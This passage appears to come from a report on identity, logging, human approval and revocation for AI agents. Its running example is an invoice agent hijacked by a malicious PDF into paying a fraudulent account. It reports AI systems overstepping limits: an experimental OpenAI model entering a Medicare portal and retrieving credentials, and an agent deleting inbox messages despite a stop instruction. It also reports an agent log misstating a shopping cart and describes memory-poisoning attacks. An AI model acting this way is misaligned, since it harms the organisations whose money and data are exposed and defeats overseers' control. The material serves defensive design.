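| Which program requested it? | Any program that uses the account | The invoice agent, 7f3a |
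| Whose authority did the program use? | Unknown | Ana's |
| Why did the service allow it? | Unknown | The supplier was on the list and the amount was within the limit |
| Which other entries concern this request? | Only a guess from the times | Those with the number r-88c1 |
| Had the agent passed its environment check? | Unknown | Yes, at 08:55 |
| Why did the agent choose that account? | Unknown | Unknown |
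| Did Ana know about the payment? | Unknown | Unknown |

The fuller entry still doesn't explain the fraud, because the account number came from a PDF and the draft's minimum fields don't include the source of the content behind a request. Surapani and colleagues want enforcement points to use that information, so a company that follows their advice would already have it and could log it.

The draft also doesn't specify how much detail a log entry must give about the action. An entry containing only "make a payment" would arguably meet the minimum, but the investigator couldn't tell which account received the money.

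### Joining three logs

The payment service knows what it received and what it did. To find out where the request came from, the investigator also needs the logs of the authorisation server and the agent's software:

| Time (UTC) | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Authorisation server | Ana approved payments, and the server issued token t-19 to invoice agent 7f3a |
| 09:12 | Agent's software | The PDF sub-agent returned €4,200 and the account ending 0931 |
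| 09:14 | Agent's software | The invoice agent sent request r-88c1 |
| 09:14 | Payment service | The service allowed r-88c1 under token t-19 |

The investigator starts with the last entry. Its request number leads to the agent's log, which leads to the PDF. The request number doesn't appear in the authorisation server's log, because the server issued the token 44 minutes before the agent made the request. The token identifier connects those two logs.

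When an agent exchanges one token for another, the authorisation server has to log the identifiers of both. Otherwise, the investigator can't trace the new token back to Ana's approval. Matching entries by time is unreliable, since the clocks on different machines may differ and a busy service may handle many requests in the same second.

If the agent chooses the request number, a faulty or hijacked agent could use the same number for two payments. The payment service can avoid confusion by adding its own number. If the service uses transaction tokens, all its programs can log the transaction number in the token.

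Kasselman and colleagues recommend comparing events across agents, tools, services and models while the system is running, not only after something has gone wrong. This could reveal a replayed request or a confused deputy. They require the log entries but only recommend the comparison, so a company could keep three logs, never try to join them, and still follow the draft's mandatory rules.

### Why the agent's own log isn't enough

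If the company had only the agent's log, it would have weaker evidence that the payment took place. An attacker who controls the agent's software may be able to delete or invent entries. Even software that works correctly records what it requested, which may differ from what happened. For example, if the connection fails just after the bank sends the money, the agent might log a failed payment.

The language model's explanation of its actions is even weaker evidence, because it is generated text that may be wrong or may repeat something an attacker put in the PDF. A useful agent log therefore comes from the ordinary software around the model, which can record each document the model received and each tool call it proposed.

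The payment service's log is better evidence of the payment than the agent's log because the agent can't edit it and the service records its own decision. The service's operator could still have a reason to alter the log, perhaps to hide that the service skipped a check. The service also never received the PDF, so the investigator needs the agent's log to find out where the account number came from.

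The company can make the agent's log more reliable by sending each entry immediately to storage outside the sandbox, where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the agent at 09:12 could write false entries from then on, but couldn't change the record of the document that let the attacker in.

Disagreement between the logs is also useful evidence. If the agent's log has a request for €3,000 and the payment service's log has one for €30,000, either somebody changed the request on the way or one of the logs is wrong.

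### Credential, instance and person

The joined logs are good evidence that the invoice agent's credential was used, but they don't prove that the agent used it. A thief may have copied the credential, or another program in the same container may have used it.

Attributing the payment to an instance takes more information. In this example, 7f3a belongs to a single run, but the kind of workload identifier the draft uses might cover runs for Ana and five other clerks. The draft's minimum has no separate field for the instance, so the investigator would need a session number, or would have to hope that the request number leads to the right session in the agent's log.

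Attributing the payment to a responsible person is even harder. Ana's name is in the entry because she delegated her authority, but she didn't choose the account. Surapani and colleagues point out that an action may involve four different parties: the one that chooses it, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Here the model chose the account after reading an attacker's text, and somebody at the company had set up the payment service without a check on account numbers.

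The logs can help to establish each person's part in this, but who should bear the loss depends on the company's rules, its contracts and the law. A company that checked only the "on behalf of" field would blame Ana.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They say few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. To challenge the €4,200 payment, Ana would need access to the record, including the entries that show where the account number came from.

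### What a hash chain can reveal

Someone inside the company might try to hide the fraud by editing the log. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which means that an investigator can detect a change, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A common one is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash of the previous entry:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

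H is a function that produces a completely different result if even one character changes. Three entries in the payment service's log might look like this, with invented and much shortened hashes:

```
1  09:02  EUR 1150.00 to account ending 7718   previous 0000   hash 4be1
2  09:14  EUR 4200.00 to account ending 0931   previous 4be1   hash a07c
3  09:40  EUR 3000.00 to account ending 5520   previous a07c   hash 19d6
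```

Suppose an administrator changes the account in the second entry to the supplier's real one, which ends in 2207. An investigator who recomputes that entry's hash gets e35f instead of a07c and knows that somebody has altered the entry. If the administrator also replaces a07c with e35f, the second entry looks correct, but the third still records the previous hash as a07c, which no longer matches.

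The administrator could then recompute the third entry too. The whole chain would be consistent, because anyone who can write to the log can compute hashes. The company can detect this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The auditor's copy would end in 19d6, but the rewritten chain would end in a different hash. The auditor's copy would also reveal whether the administrator had deleted the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

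The chain can't show that an event never reached the log. If the payment service made another payment at 09:25 and didn't log it, the third entry would still follow correctly from the second. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. To find the missing payment, the company would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as its bank statement.

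A hash chain preserves false entries just as it does true ones. If the agent logs a wrong account number at 09:14, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the number since.

### Personal data, tokens and storage

A log that can trace every payment also records when Ana works, what she delegates and how quickly she responds to requests. The agent's log may contain much more, including the emails and invoices that the model read. The company could limit what the log exposes by storing only a reference to each document and its hash there, and keeping the document where fewer people can open it.

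A thief who found a valid token in a log could use it. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the advice in the OAuth security guidelines to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token. Investigators can still match entries by identifier or hash, neither of which would let a thief make a payment.

Hashing works for tokens because they are long and random. It gives much less protection to a name or staff number, because somebody could hash every employee's name and look for a match. The company could instead log a random number for Ana and keep the list that connects numbers with people in a separate, restricted system.

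This also makes deletion easier. Removing Ana's name from an old entry would break the hash chain, but deleting her line in the separate list would not. The company can also start a new chain each month and delete old months in full.

The draft leaves the retention period to each company's security policy. Under EU data protection law, a company can't keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, but if the company deleted its logs after 30 days, it would no longer have the records needed to answer the bookkeeper's question in November.

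Large logs are also expensive to search. In the week before it appeared at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The review used about 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

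### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

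These duties are much less specific than the IETF draft. Article 12 doesn't mention an agent identifier, a delegated user or tamper evidence. It lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act rules for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

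Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its logging duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent. They probably would apply to a similar agent that rejected job applicants.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the model to research spending on medicines, as part of its internal training and evaluation. Documents that the government tabled in parliament made it possible for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct most of this timeline:

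| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model accesses the portal, early on 19 June in Australia |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox to which the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
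| 19 September | By this date, the Prime Minister's office knows |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and is also the source for the report to the Signals Directorate. On either account, OpenAI took about 55 days to notice and about another 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

OpenAI's records already contained evidence of the incident, but nobody had looked. According to Information Age, the company found the incident by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

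The company's description of those records also changed. The email of 10 September said that the model had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password", read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised and gave a longer account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had now found that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. OpenAI still said that the model hadn't accessed individual patient records. The continuing review may explain the difference, but outsiders can't check either version without the logs.

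Much less is public about the government's records, but whatever the portal logged in June doesn't seem to have alerted anyone. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

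Services Australia responded to the email by testing whether the vulnerability existed. The test could confirm that what OpenAI described was technically possible, but not that the model had done it. To confirm what the model did, investigators would need the portal's record of the requests it received and the files that changed.

The two sides also disagree about what the model did. Albanese said it had found a way around repeated refusals. Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the model may simply have gone there. That explanation came before OpenAI's fuller account and doesn't deal with the commands or the credentials.

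Accounts also conflict over what the model wrote to the server. Albanese spoke of data in a database, while OpenAI spoke of files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog summary of the press coverage, reports a suggestion from Martin's outlet that the files may have been chart images, which the portal creates whenever somebody requests a chart. A log showing which request created each file could settle this. As of September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs. In November the government published its review's recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

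It isn't clear that an agent ID would have shortened the delay. According to OpenAI, the model needed no account or password, so the portal had no login step where it could demand an ID. It could have logged an ID sent with the requests, but someone would still have had to notice that the requests were unusual. If Services Australia had noticed them in June, an ID naming OpenAI as the operator would have let the agency contact the company directly.

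After mid-August, OpenAI knew that the model was its own and which agency's website it had accessed, so identification problems don't explain the delay that followed. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email then spent almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

An ID might have helped more with the agents that visited the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. IT-Online reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents had used third-party browsing and download services, so the institute's log may contain those services' addresses rather than OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that probed the institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with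 cases it was already reviewing. A verifiable identifier in each request would have made it easier to link these agents to OpenAI, provided that the third-party services passed it on.

How long logs are kept could matter as much as what they record. OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the access. An agency that deleted its web logs after 60 days would have had no record of the access to compare with the company's account.

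The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A deadline that ran from the developer's discovery of an incident could have shortened the 29 days between mid-August and the email, but not the 55 days in which nobody had read the records.

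## When does a person's approval count as authorisation?

When the €6,200 invoice exceeded the invoice agent's limit, Ana approved the payment and the payment service carried it out. Suppose the request had appeared in the agent's own chat window, where Ana clicked "Approve" and the agent told the payment service that she had agreed. The service would not have received the click itself, so it would have had to rely on the agent's report. An agent that had followed an instruction hidden in a PDF could report a click that never happened, or show Ana one payment and submit another.

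Kasselman and colleagues therefore don't accept such a click as authorisation. Their draft lets an agent ask for confirmation in its own interface, but the agent must not treat the answer as sufficient. It has to turn Ana's answer into a grant that the authorisation server issues and the payment service can verify. The server also makes the final decision. If company policy doesn't let clerks approve payments above €10,000, for example, the server can refuse such a payment even after Ana has said yes.

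### Asking Ana on her phone

To obtain the approval, the draft suggests a protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which contacts the user outside the agent's interface. For the €6,200 invoice, it could work like this:

1. The payment service refuses the payment because the amount is over the limit.
2. The invoice agent asks the authorisation server for permission to make this payment.
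3. The server sends a notification to the authenticator app on Ana's phone.
4. Ana approves or denies the request there.
5. If she approves, the server issues a token, which the agent presents to the payment service.

A hijacked agent can't press the button on Ana's phone, but it still chooses what to request. If it took a false account number from an invoice, the notification will contain that number.

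Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA is a poor fit for approval in the middle of a task, because only the client can start the exchange. In this example, the payment service is the first to detect that the payment needs approval, but it can only refuse the request and leave the agent to ask. If Ana is at lunch, the agent has to keep a half-finished task open, and its original token may expire before she responds. South notes that tasks which outlast their tokens need a secure way to renew those tokens without giving the agent more permission than it needs.

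The IETF's workload-identity group had some debate at its June meeting about whether the application should handle later approvals instead (IETF, 2026). A payment application has more information about invoices than an authorisation server does, so it could show Ana a better question. Her answer would still have to reach the payment service in a form that the agent can't forge.

### Supplier A on the phone, supplier B in the request

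Suppose Ana approves a payment of €6,200 to supplier A, but the agent submits a payment for the same amount to supplier B. If the authorisation server had responded to her approval by issuing a token for any payment up to €10,000, the payment service would accept the request. Her approval would have become what *CIBA adds human approval to agent actions beyond the browser*, a trade analysis by NHIMG, calls "a generic permission grant".

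To refuse the payment, the service needs the details of what Ana approved, and it has to compare them with the payment order:

| Detail | Ana approved | The agent submitted | What could happen if the approval left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A | B | The agent could pay somebody else |
| Account | Ending 4410 | Ending 8826 | The money could go to a false account in supplier A's name |
| Amount | €6,200 | €6,200 | The agent could pay more |
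| Invoice | 0412 | 0412 | The agent could use the approval for another invoice |
| Agent | 7f3a | 7f3a | Another program could use a stolen approval |
| Approval number, valid once | ap-31 | ap-31 | The agent could pay twice |
| Expiry | 10:00 | Sent at 09:40 | The agent could use the approval weeks later |

The supplier and the account don't match, so the service refuses. A service that compared only the amount and the agent would have paid.

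The text on Ana's phone has to come from the same fields. Otherwise the agent could describe the payment as "the usual invoice from supplier A" while the fields contained supplier B.

Strict matching also creates extra work. If supplier A corrects the invoice to €6,180, the service will refuse the new amount and Ana will have to approve the payment again. The company could let an approval cover any lower amount, but the account should still have to match exactly.

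### What the identity record tells Ana

The notification could include some of the agent's identity metadata. Ana would then know that the request came from invoice agent 7f3a and not from the agent that answers suppliers' emails, and that it was using her authority. This could help her notice a request that had nothing to do with her work. She could also see the model version and the double payment in March. Knowing about the double payment, she could check whether the company has already paid this invoice.

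None of this shows that the payment is right. To check that, Ana needs the purchase order, confirmation that the goods arrived and the account number on file. In the €4,200 fraud, her phone could have shown an accurate identity record next to the attacker's account number.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' permission requests. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, their familiarity with the agent, and where it was running. An identity record helps mainly with familiarity, but familiarity can also make people less careful. One of 12 AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described checking an agent's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become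 mindless."

A bad record seems to have the opposite effect. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. An incident history would therefore probably influence Ana, but no one seems to have tested whether it would help her make better decisions.

### Before, during and after the task

Salerno and colleagues summarise interviews with developers in which Dhanorkar's team identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent acts. Ana can set the supplier list, correct the agent's plan for the morning or approve a particular payment, and each can prevent a loss.

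A person can intervene during a task only if they are watching and have a control that the agent can't ignore. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If Ana notices the fifth payment of €4,900 in an hour, she needs to be able to withdraw the agent's permission at the payment service, because a message to the agent may have no effect.

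A review afterwards can take longer and draw on more evidence, such as bank statements and suppliers' replies. It works well for reversible actions, but the company discovered the €4,200 fraud too late to recall the payment. As a compromise for reversible actions, Yan suggests that the agent go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. With a bank transfer, the countdown would have to end before the money leaves.

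Besides the right to challenge an action afterwards, Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to intervene while the agent is working.

### How often people approve

South warns that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of requests and start to approve them by reflex, which is called consent fatigue or approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

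A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic recognises that most prompts probably concerned routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, since people may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it's dangerous.

Incident reports give more direct evidence that the prompts contribute to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run.

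### How often reviewers catch a bad action

Four studies from 2026 measured how well people detect an agent's mistakes. The fourth, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent that browses the web.

| Study | What people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command during a coding session | They blocked 143 (13.6%) |
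| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task | Those who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the seven |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers received code with hidden defects that passed the visible checks | They fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 people worked with the agent on three web tasks | 16 of 31 completed attempts were wrong |

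The rates aren't comparable because the mistakes differed in kind and difficulty. Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's partly because their prompts described each action in plain language and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless.

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with consent fatigue, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting a real project might do better. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

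People often don't know that they have missed something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who failed to fix a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Experience with AI agents didn't help, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. For Ana, this suggests that knowing the company's suppliers matters more than experience with the agent.

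A better display may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. In an earlier test, the participant believed the agent's log when it showed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two.

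### Fewer prompts or more review?

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest argument for fewer prompts. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the human testers caught only six. Asking people about every command as well would therefore have added very little protection.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because people who approve commands by hand may be doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

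The automated check could often recognise a dangerous command from the command itself and the state of the project. It wouldn't have this advantage with invoices, because a false invoice may look exactly like a genuine one, and only somebody who knows that the company never ordered the goods can tell the difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

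Yan's experiment also shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. One group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The main reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the rule-writers saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, but "ask" clearly gave less protection than people might expect. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without stopping a necessary one, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

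Software could also learn from a user's past answers and stop asking about similar cases. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a model that predicted users' decisions with 94.4% accuracy for its high-confidence predictions. But the same study found that users grant agents too much access, and an accurate prediction would repeat that mistake. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired.

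The invoice agent should send Ana fewer prompts so that she has more time for each one. The payment service can pay automatically when the account matches the supplier records, a purchase order exists and the total is within the monthly limit. Ana would decide on large payments, changed accounts and anything over the monthly limit. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. At ten minutes each, Ana could review six payments in an hour, but 200 would take her more than 33 hours.

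Ana would also need to learn about her mistakes. The programmers fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of the improvement. The company could occasionally send Ana a harmless test request with a wrong account number and tell her whether she caught it. It should also check a random sample of the automatic payments afterwards, since the account and purchase order can match even if the goods never arrived.

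## How do mismatches between the layers create risk?

The company stores information about the invoice agent in several places. Its directory, a database of staff and software, lists the agent's owner and whether the agent may run. The authorisation server stores the tokens it issued, the payment service stores the limits, and the logs record what the agent did. Different people update these systems at different times. When two of the systems hold conflicting information about the agent, money can leave the company even though every system is working as designed.

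### One credential for six clerks

"The agent" often refers to different things in different systems. *AI Identity* distinguishes four things that can have an identity, each with its own lifespan. A model stays the same until somebody retrains it. An agent, meaning a model configured with a system prompt and tools, lasts for a session or a task. A workload may exist only briefly, and a delegated identity lasts as long as the permission behind it.

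Suppose the company had run one payment program for Ana and five other clerks and given it a single workload credential. A malicious PDF hijacks the session working for Ana. The payment service can identify the program but not the session, so the company has to either stop all six sessions or let the hijacked one continue. If somebody later files the incident under the program's identifier, it also counts against the five unaffected sessions.

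The company can fix this by also giving every run its own identifier and including it in the tokens and log entries. It can then stop one session, or use the workload identifier to stop them all if the program itself is faulty.

The company also needs a rule for what counts as the same run. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for services that host AI systems, some of them tentatively:

| What happens | Identifier | Link |
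|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | New instance part | None needed |
| A user reopens a saved session | The old one stays | If the host assigns a new one, it links to the old one |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each branch | Both link to the original |
| Software combines several instances into a composite | A new one for the composite | It can link to its parts, which may continue to run separately |
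| A customer fine-tunes the system | New system part | It links to the original system |
| The host replaces the underlying model | New system part | Not specified |

A reopened session keeps its identifier because its earlier incidents and context still help explain its behaviour. Branches need separate identifiers because what happens in one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

The platform can create a branch of the invoice agent by accident if it restores the agent from a saved state after an apparent crash while the original is still running. Both copies then have the same history and identifier, so if one pays the wrong supplier, nobody can tell from the log which one did it. The platform should treat the restored copy as a branch unless it has confirmed that the original has stopped.

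A host can't always apply these rules. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user's own software combines the outputs of two hosted instances, and the hosts can't detect the composite. A user can also paste the text of an old session into a new one without creating a link between them, so a missing link is poor evidence that a session has no history. Hosts could look for copied text by comparing a user's inputs across sessions, but Chan and colleagues think that may be too invasive outside high-stakes uses.

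### A suspended agent with a working token

An agent's status changes over its lifetime, and each layer has to respond to the change. The company's directory could use four states:

| State | Credential and tokens | Sandbox | Identity record and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | None yet | Not running | The record has a named owner |
| Active | The company issues and renews them | Running | Entries accumulate |
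| Suspended | The company stops renewing them, and services refuse any that remain | Frozen for investigators | The company keeps them and adds the reason |
| Retired | The company withdraws them permanently | Deleted | The company keeps them for a set period and never reuses the identifier |

It is hard to make services refuse the tokens a suspended agent still holds. The payment service checks a signed token without consulting the directory, so a change in the directory doesn't affect the check.

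Suppose the authorisation server issues the invoice agent a 60-minute token at 09:00. Ana notices strange payments, and her manager suspends the agent at 09:10. The agent has been paying €5,000, exactly its limit, every two minutes, and its next payment is due at 09:11. The token still works until 10:00, so 25 more payments can go through, the last at 09:59. The company could lose €125,000 after suspending the agent.

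With five-minute tokens, the worst case is that the server issues one just before the suspension. The payments at 09:11 and 09:13 go through and the one at 09:15 fails, so the loss is €10,000. A monthly limit of €25,000 would also help, stopping even the agent with the 60-minute token after five payments, or sooner if it had already spent some of the allowance.

Short-lived tokens work only if the authorisation server checks the directory before it issues each one. Otherwise, a suspended agent can keep working by collecting a new token every five minutes. The server must make the same check when an agent presents a refresh token, a longer-lived token that a client exchanges for new access tokens. With five-minute tokens, each agent also makes 12 requests an hour instead of one, and an outage at the authorisation server would stop every agent within five minutes.

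The payment service could instead check with the authorisation server before every payment that the token is still active. A suspension would then take effect at the next payment, if the server has the new status. One lookup every two minutes is no burden. A busy document store might save the replies to avoid thousands of lookups, but if it keeps them for ten minutes, an agent can continue reading files for up to ten minutes after its suspension.

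### Shared Signals and CAEP

The identity systems can also notify the payment service as soon as something changes. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Shared Signals Framework for sending notices of security events between systems. They pair it with a profile that defines the content of the notices, such as the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). A notice might report an ended session, a disabled account, a rise in an agent's risk level, or a suspected token replay.

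For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The payment service subscribes to notices from the company's identity systems.
2. At 09:10 the manager suspends the agent in the directory.
3. The identity system sends a notice that the agent is disabled.
4. The payment service discards any saved decisions about the agent and refuses its token, although the token doesn't expire until 10:00.

If steps 3 and 4 take less than a minute, the payment at 09:11 fails and the company loses nothing more.

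The draft makes the subscription optional, but a receiver that gets a notice must enforce the change "without undue delay" and stop using any saved decision or token that is no longer valid. The receiver can end the session, reduce the agent's privileges, obtain a new token with tighter limits or evaluate its policy again.

The draft doesn't define "undue delay" in minutes. A five-minute delay might be acceptable for a calendar, but here it would allow two more payments. The company could set its own limit and test it by suspending a harmless test agent and measuring the time until every service refuses it.

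The receiver must also know which tokens the notice affects. If the notice contains a workload identifier and the token contains an OAuth client ID, the payment service needs a list that connects them. It needs a rule for sub-agents too, because their tokens may mention the suspended invoice agent only as an earlier actor. The safest rule for payments is to refuse any token with a suspended agent anywhere in its chain.

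Notices can also get lost, so the company still needs short-lived tokens. A five-minute token limits the loss to two payments even if the notice never arrives. Neither measure recalls a payment that the bank has already sent.

### A new model under an old record

In spring the company's operations team moves the invoice agent to a new model and gives it a tool for updating suppliers' details. Nobody tells the security team, which maintains the agent's identity record, so the record still contains the old model version and the old list of tools.

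A rule that only approved model versions may make payments now gives the wrong result because it reads the version from the record. The new tool is more dangerous because it lets the agent edit the supplier records that the payment service checks account numbers against. An attacker's invoice could get the agent to change the account number on file and then pay that account, and the check would find no difference.

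The company can prevent much of this by having the software that deploys the agent update its record in the same step. It can also check whether the record still matches the agent. *AI Identity* mentions a hash of the system prompt as one way to identify a configured agent, and the company could extend the hash to the tool list and the model version. If the provisioning service compared hashes before renewing each credential, and refused when they differed, an agent with hourly credentials could run under an outdated record for at most an hour.

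Under Chan and colleagues' rule, replacing the model also requires a new system identifier. Approvals tied to the old identifier stop applying until somebody reviews the new system, which is a sensible default for an agent that moves money. But the new identifier would have no history. The company should link it to the old one, as Chan and colleagues recommend for fine-tuned systems, so that the double payment in March remains visible.

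A hash of the configuration still matches after the agent's memory changes, because the prompt, tools and model stay the same. Chu describes how a document that an agent finds during a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. He also cites MINJA, an attack that planted false memories in 98.2% of attempts using only ordinary queries. The invoice agent probably needs little memory between sessions, so the company could clear its memory each morning.

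### An agent nobody registered

Ben builds his own agent to help with disputed invoices and gives it the API key he uses for the payment service. The directory has no entry for this agent, and the log attributes everything it does to Ben.

If Ben's agent malfunctions, nobody can suspend it in the directory. The company can withdraw the key, but only if somebody realises that an agent is using it, and withdrawing it also interrupts Ben's own work. If Ben leaves and the company closes his login but forgets the key, his agent may keep paying invoices. Notices and configuration checks don't help with an agent that the company doesn't know about.

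Agents without identities of their own seem to be common. According to figures that *AI Identity* cites from other sources, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties with their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Others let agents use people's credentials. The figures count organisations, so they don't show what share of agents is unregistered.

The company can find such agents by comparing the activity in its logs with what a person could plausibly do. If Ben's key is used to make payments at three in the morning, or forty payments in a minute, a program is probably using it. The company could also stop accepting static keys for payments and require a credential that only registered software can obtain.

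Chan and colleagues suggest a milder approach for financial services: slowing down agents that present no ID instead of excluding them. Ben's agent could make 30 payments of €5,000 in an hour at the invoice agent's pace, a total of €150,000. A limit of one payment an hour for callers without an agent ID would reduce that to €5,000. But the service can't tell Ben from his agent when both use his key, so the limit would slow him down as well.

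Registration also has to be easy. If it takes three weeks and five signatures, Ben will go on using his own key.

### When another company has to act

The invoice agent pays through a bank, which may issue its own token because it trusts the company's authorisation server. When the company suspends the agent at 09:10, the bank's token continues to work. The company can't cancel that token itself, so it has to tell the bank about the suspension and wait for the bank to act.

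The bank could subscribe to the company's notices. Their contract could also cap the lifetime of the bank's tokens, set a deadline for acting on a suspension, and name a contact who answers at night.

Websites also need a way to warn an agent's operator. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that starts to spam many websites. Each site can revoke the agent's API token and perhaps block its internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every site received the same agent ID, they could all report the problem to the operator, who could then shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the operator responding to the reports.

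### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites owned by the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to other services, particularly Salesforce, where companies store information about their own customers. These connections used OAuth, so Drift held tokens that gave it access to each Drift customer's data.

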